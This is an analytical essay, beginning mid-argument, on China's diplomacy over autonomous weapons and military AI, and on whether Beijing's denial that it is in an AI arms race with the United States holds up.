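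This reply would be convincing if all countries had to regulate acceptable weapons in the same way, but China wants each to choose its own measures according to its national situation. The critics are therefore right about the ban and mostly right about the proposal as a whole. Banning any weapon that both selects its own targets and gives people no way to stop it would answer much of their complaint and cover the swarm.

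### Summits, votes and treaty talks

China has been most willing to support general texts. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) outside the UN. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, China, the United States and dozens of other countries endorsed a short call to action. China did not endorse the more detailed Blueprint for Action that about 60 countries supported at the Seoul summit in September 2024. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a declaration, but China and the United States did not.

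None of these texts is binding. China prefers universal rules made through the UN, which may partly explain why it stayed out of the later two, but the first summit was also held outside the UN.

At the UN, China has often abstained. It did so in 2023 on the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In October 2025 it abstained on a Mexican draft about the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations voting record, the other four permanent members of the Security Council voted against it. Days later China voted for three opening paragraphs of a broader draft on military AI, while the United States opposed one of them and abstained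 on the other two.

China's *Working paper* (2025) called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for discussing lethal autonomous weapons. In November 2025, the First Committee asked CCW members to finish the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

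The CCW's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide what came next. Most participants wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the two governments weakened the text over five days. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. The participants agreed to two more years of talks, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

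Løvold does not mention China. The campaigners quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) named the United States, Israel and Russia among about a dozen opponents of a treaty, but did not mention China either. These omissions are only weak evidence that China wanted a treaty, because under consensus rules any government with doubts can keep quiet while others block it. China has defended those rules, which would also let it veto a definition broader than its own.

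### China's talks with the United States

China's clearest commitment on human control concerns nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published this point in their accounts of the meeting. The commitment covers only that decision, so either country could still use AI to detect a missile launch or advise its leaders. A false warning could then mislead the person who decides. Neither government voted for the Mexican draft on nuclear command a year later.

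Xi and Donald Trump discussed AI again in Washington in September 2026. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. These steps might keep an accident from escalating, but they do not restrict any weapon.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time the accounts differ. According to China's readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout presents this as Xi's view, reports no agreement on it and does not mention military decisions. The quoted words also appear in the 2023 initiative, in a passage about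 what AI developers in general should do.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described something more definite the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called the agreement one of the major achievements of Trump's trip. But he described its scope in three different ways. He first said that people were to be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would include the choice of a single target. He then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The last version would allow a general to order an attack and let AI choose every target.

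Treasury Secretary Bessent's television interview is weaker evidence than the matching accounts from Lima, though the leaders may well have privately agreed on something that Beijing chose not to publish. If Bessent is right, the Shenzhen agreement goes further than the Lima statement because it also covers conventional forces, where PLA writers see most of AI's uses.

The meeting did not settle the argument over access. Three days before it, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said American laboratories' technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese AI.

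## Why Beijing says it is not in an AI arms race, and whether the argument holds

China's most direct denial is in the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), which says that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race with other countries". The same sentence says that China instead "advances its military intelligence" and builds modern forces according to global military trends, its security requirements, practical defence needs and the state of its military development.

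"Military intelligence" almost certainly translates 军事智能化, military intelligentization, since the usual meaning, spying, makes little sense here. The government therefore denies that it is racing and confirms in the same sentence that it is spreading AI through the PLA.

Beijing's denial that it is in an AI arms race applies an older promise to a new field. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, compared China's arms control white papers of 1995, 2005 and 2025 and found the promise never to join an arms race in all three. Only the 2025 paper has a chapter on emerging fields such as AI.

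### What counts as an arms race

In a standard definition, the American political scientist Samuel Huntington described an arms race as a progressive, competitive build-up in peacetime by two states or coalitions, caused by "conflicting purposes or mutual fears" (*Arms Races*, 1958). Colin Gray set out four conditions in *The Arms Race Phenomenon* (1971): the parties must be conscious of their antagonism, design their forces with each other in mind, compete in the quantity or quality of those forces, and increase or improve them rapidly.

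Neither definition requires anyone to seek superiority. A government that builds quickly because it is afraid of falling behind is still racing.

Beijing offers no definition of an arms race, but it comes closest in the white paper's section on nuclear weapons. In the Chinese text, which Guo and Yu quoted in *全面阐释政策实践,展现中方坚定决心* (2025), China says it never competes with other countries over investment, numbers or scale. That standard suits warheads better than AI, because new targeting software can make a brigade much more dangerous without adding a soldier or a drone. That improvement would count under Gray's definition.

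The government has not set out its case as a formal argument, but the white paper implies one:

1. An arms race means building up forces in reaction to rivals and in pursuit of superiority.
2. China builds to meet its own needs, under a defensive policy.
3. China is therefore not in an arms race.

The first premise defines an arms race more narrowly than scholars do because it adds the pursuit of superiority. Without that condition, the argument depends on whether China's needs really are its own rather than a response to rivals.

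### Are China's needs its own?

The first of China's four criteria, global military trends, depends on other countries because those trends are largely what the strongest armed forces are doing. PLA writers treat the United States as the main example. China's security requirements also depend on rivals. The State Council Information Office opens its white paper by describing a world in which "a certain country" expands its armaments, strengthens alliances in Asia and places missiles near China. Mokry notes that the Chinese phrase could be plural, but the official English is singular and the context suggests it means the United States.

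Beijing could reply that it is adapting to technology rather than to Washington. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that the military use of AI had become an "irreversible trend", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). The idea has Marxist roots. *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), a *PLA Daily* article, opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that once armies can use a technical advance, it forces them to change how they fight, often against their commanders' will.

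This argument is partly right. Armies did not adopt radio or the jet engine only because a particular enemy had done so, and China would probably want AI in its logistics even if it had no rivals. But most of the urgency comes from the possibility of fighting an enemy that already has the technology, since an army with no conceivable enemy could wait for AI to become cheap and reliable.

Several Chinese scholars blame the United States for military AI competition, but they also describe China's build-up as partly a response to it. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, argue that America's turn to military AI will push other countries to make similar changes, and advise China to prepare its response. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, warn that the United States could set off an "intelligentized arms race". They want China to raise its own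 intelligentized combat capability "greatly" while promoting global rules.

### Does a defensive aim rule out a race?

China's defence policy could be entirely defensive and still feed an arms race. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. Steps that one country takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. Suppose the PLA builds AI that tracks warships, and drone swarms that attack them, to keep American carriers away from the Chinese coast. The same system would help it blockade Taiwan. Taiwan and the United States would then have reason to buy better jammers and more drones, which PLA planners would count as a new threat. This could happen even if neither side wanted a war or an advantage. Beijing would regard even the blockade as a defence of its sovereignty, so calling its policy defensive does little to reassure its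 neighbours.

Chinese scholars disagree about how dangerous military AI is. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, think it will strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrence without upsetting nuclear stability, and so help preserve a fragile balance between them. This view supports Beijing's case best, since a build-up that steadied the balance would be little cause for alarm. But Huang Zhong (2020), in *智能武器*, argues that intelligent weapons will worsen the security dilemma and make a new arms race unavoidable. Which view is right depends largely on whether each side can tell what the other's AI can do, and with software it usually can't.

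Beijing's main reply is that other countries are the ones seeking supremacy. In the white paper it accuses the "certain country" of pursuing "absolute strategic superiority", and in 2021 it asked major countries to forgo absolute military advantage. The charge has substance, since the White House called its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race* and made American dominance in AI an explicit goal.

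But China's accusation that the United States is racing for superiority weakens its own denial that it is in an arms race. If China is building forces to prevent that superiority, both countries are in the race, whoever started it. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, stated the aim more bluntly than diplomats do. "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance," he said in Malaysia, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). Gao doesn't speak for the state. Still, if China will not accept second place and the United States insists on first, China is hard to distinguish from a competitor in a race.

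China also points to its defence budget, which the State Council Information Office says is lower than America's as a share of the economy, per person and per soldier. This is a better argument because it concerns the speed and scale of the build-up rather than its motive. The announced budget rose by 7.2 per cent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, faster than the economy but not at a wartime rate. The budget total does not show how quickly spending on AI is growing.

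In the same white paper, China says that it has never engaged in a nuclear arms race and never will. But the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s of nuclear warheads in 2020 and the low 600s in 2024. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) interprets this expansion as an effort to secure China's ability to retaliate, and notes that Chinese analysts have long named American missile defence as a main reason for it. That would make the expansion defensive, but also fast and partly a response to a rival. Judging by this precedent, Beijing's promise not to race in AI is not a reason for other governments to expect a small or slow build-up.

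### What the PLA has bought

Procurement records offer a check on official statements. For their CSET study *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) searched more than 66,000 PLA procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. The largest group, about a third, was for intelligent and autonomous vehicles, mostly drones. The researchers estimated that the PLA was spending more than 1.6 billion dollars a year on AI, roughly 1 per cent of China's official defence budget at the time.

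*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, CSET, 2025) covers a later period. It uses 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024 for AI-related contracts, which went to 1,560 organizations. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, nearly three quarters were companies outside the traditional state defence sector. Military-civil fusion was evidently bringing new suppliers to the PLA, although the government now mentions the policy less.

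Neither study can establish how fast the PLA's use of AI is growing. The researchers used different samples and methods, so the larger number in 2025 does not mean purchases rose eightfold. Both studies also relied on public notices, which leave out classified contracts and probably the most sensitive weapons. Finally, a contract does not show whether a unit uses the equipment or whether it works.

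The records are even weaker evidence of motive. A tender for a drone usually lists its range, payload and price, and would look much the same whether the buyer was copying an American programme or replacing an old aircraft. Purchases designed against a particular opponent are better evidence. Fedasiuk and colleagues found the PLA interested in AI for jamming and blinding the sensor and communication networks that American forces depend on. The Pentagon's annual report on China's military, published in December 2025, goes further and describes the PLA as measuring its concepts and capabilities against the United States, its "strong enemy". The Pentagon has an interest in presenting China as a rival, but PLA theorists describe the United States in similar terms.

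Shortages of advanced chips and usable combat data slow the build-up. Chai and Hsieh expect the PLA to compensate by concentrating on particular kinds of operation and combining existing equipment in new ways. Xi's purge of the high command is also an obstacle. The Party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, in October 2025, and the authorities placed another, Zhang Youxia, under investigation in January 2026. The Pentagon thinks such removals could disrupt the PLA in the short term but leave it more capable later.

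These limits do not show that China is choosing to hold back. A runner with a bad knee may still be trying to win.

China and the United States fit Gray's first three conditions fairly well. They regard each other as adversaries, plan with each other in mind and compete over the quality of their forces. Beijing's denial is most plausible on the fourth condition, rapid improvement. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too small to meet the usual definition of an arms race. In *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (2021), Zhu Rongsheng cites an increase in the Pentagon's AI investment from about 600 million dollars in 2016 to 927 million in 2020, or roughly 11 per cent a year. This was quick growth, but from a tiny base. No comparable Chinese figures are public, and both countries have expanded their military AI programmes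 since.

Beijing's argument therefore fails, because a country can be in an arms race even if it is arming for defense or to meet its own needs. Beijing could still be right that it is not in a race if the term is strictly defined by the pace of the buildup, but China would have to publish its spending and deployments to show this.

### Rivalry over AI in general

China's statements about civilian and general-purpose AI are softer than its denial that it is in a military AI arms race. In June 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) worded the remark slightly differently in English, saying AI should not "slide into an arena of confrontation".

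On 14 September, a reporter asked Mao's colleague Guo Jiakun about calls from American AI executives to slow the development of frontier systems. One of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had described a Chinese lead in AI as a risk to American national security. According to Xinhua, Guo answered that spreading "threat narratives" and engaging in confrontation and "vicious competition" served nobody's interests.

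Both spokespeople were saying how countries should behave. Neither denied that China competes, and the phrase "vicious competition" (恶性竞争) does not cover ordinary competition. A denial would have been hard to defend, because the 2017 plan and the current five-year plan both use the language of competition. Military AI is the only area of AI where China claims not to be in a race at all.

Xinhua reported that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries at the Security Council on 23 September to avoid "strategic misjudgement and an arms race" in military AI, and condemned "small circles" that force others to choose sides over technology. His speech, like the 2025 white paper, presented an arms race as a danger created by other countries' conduct.

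### Why diplomats and officers sound so different

Chinese diplomats talk about restraint while PLA theorists write about overtaking a stronger enemy, and the simplest explanation is that they are addressing different audiences. Mokry sees the white paper's emphasis on fairness and access to technology as a deliberate appeal to countries that feel marginalized by export controls. The Takshashila Institution's *Disarmament with Chinese Characteristics* (2025) identifies the latest paper's main audiences as the developing countries of the "Global South" and the major powers. The paper's contents fit this reading, since it gives developing countries' access to technology far more space than the PLA's plans for AI.

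Another possibility is that the Foreign Ministry and the PLA hold different views, or do not tell each other what they are doing. There is a precedent. In January 2007 the PLA destroyed an old Chinese satellite with a missile, and the Foreign Ministry took 12 days to confirm it. Gill and Kleiber argued in *China's Space Odyssey* (2007) that the military had probably not told much of the government about the test.

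For AI, the institutional explanation is weaker, because officers also use the diplomats' language when the occasion calls for it. Xie Siqiang (2026), in *推动智能向善,共筑安全屏障*, warned that biased data could worsen strategic misjudgements and that autonomous systems could escalate a conflict if humans lost control of them. Xie works at the PLA's Academy of Military Science and wrote the article in *PLA Daily* for the opening of the Xiangshan Forum, a conference where China hosts foreign defence officials. The next day Infox, a Russian news site, reported that China's defence minister had called for more international oversight of AI. The Party leadership, which commands the military and the diplomats, has endorsed both human control and faster intelligentization.

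A less charitable explanation is that Beijing's stated position is deliberate cover for its own military ambitions in AI. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, suggested in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that vague positions might let China put pressure on other militaries while keeping its own options open. Mokry similarly sees "realpolitik in practice and a normative role in discourse", and expects Beijing to avoid constraints on itself. China's narrow definition of the autonomous weapons it would ban is consistent with this explanation.

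Calling the white paper "cover" goes too far, though. China openly says it is building intelligent forces, both in the sentence that denies an arms race and in its five-year plan. But it conceals their size and capability, as it has long done with its nuclear arsenal. Showing that the denial was a lie would require evidence that Chinese leaders privately believe they are racing, and no such evidence is public.

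The remaining explanation is that officials sincerely distinguish modernizing from racing. *China's tech advancements strengthen global peace* (Tong, 2025) takes this view, which matches the official claim that a stronger PLA makes the world more peaceful. Jiang Tianjiao has supported both military modernization and arms control, seemingly without seeing a conflict between them. In 2025, Jiang and Ding urged China to raise its intelligentized combat capability. A year later, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang presented the white paper as a move towards a more active role in arms control. Many American strategists would find this combination familiar, since their own government has often built weapons while negotiating limits.

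Some Chinese scholars do not accept the distinction. Feng Yujun and Chen Yu, in *大国竞逐新军事革命与国际安全体系的未来*, wrote around 2018 that the United States, Russia and China were all pursuing a new military revolution, and that a new arms race was faintly visible. A month after the government published its denial, Cai and Zhang (2025), in *Unintended Beneficiaries of Military AI*, counted China among the major powers "rapidly advancing military AI".

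Officials can sincerely believe that China is only modernizing and still choose the words that sound best abroad. Their sincerity and their attention to foreign audiences together explain most of the gap between China's official and military positions. But foreign defence planners cannot rely on officials' sincerity, because they have to prepare for what the PLA's systems could do.
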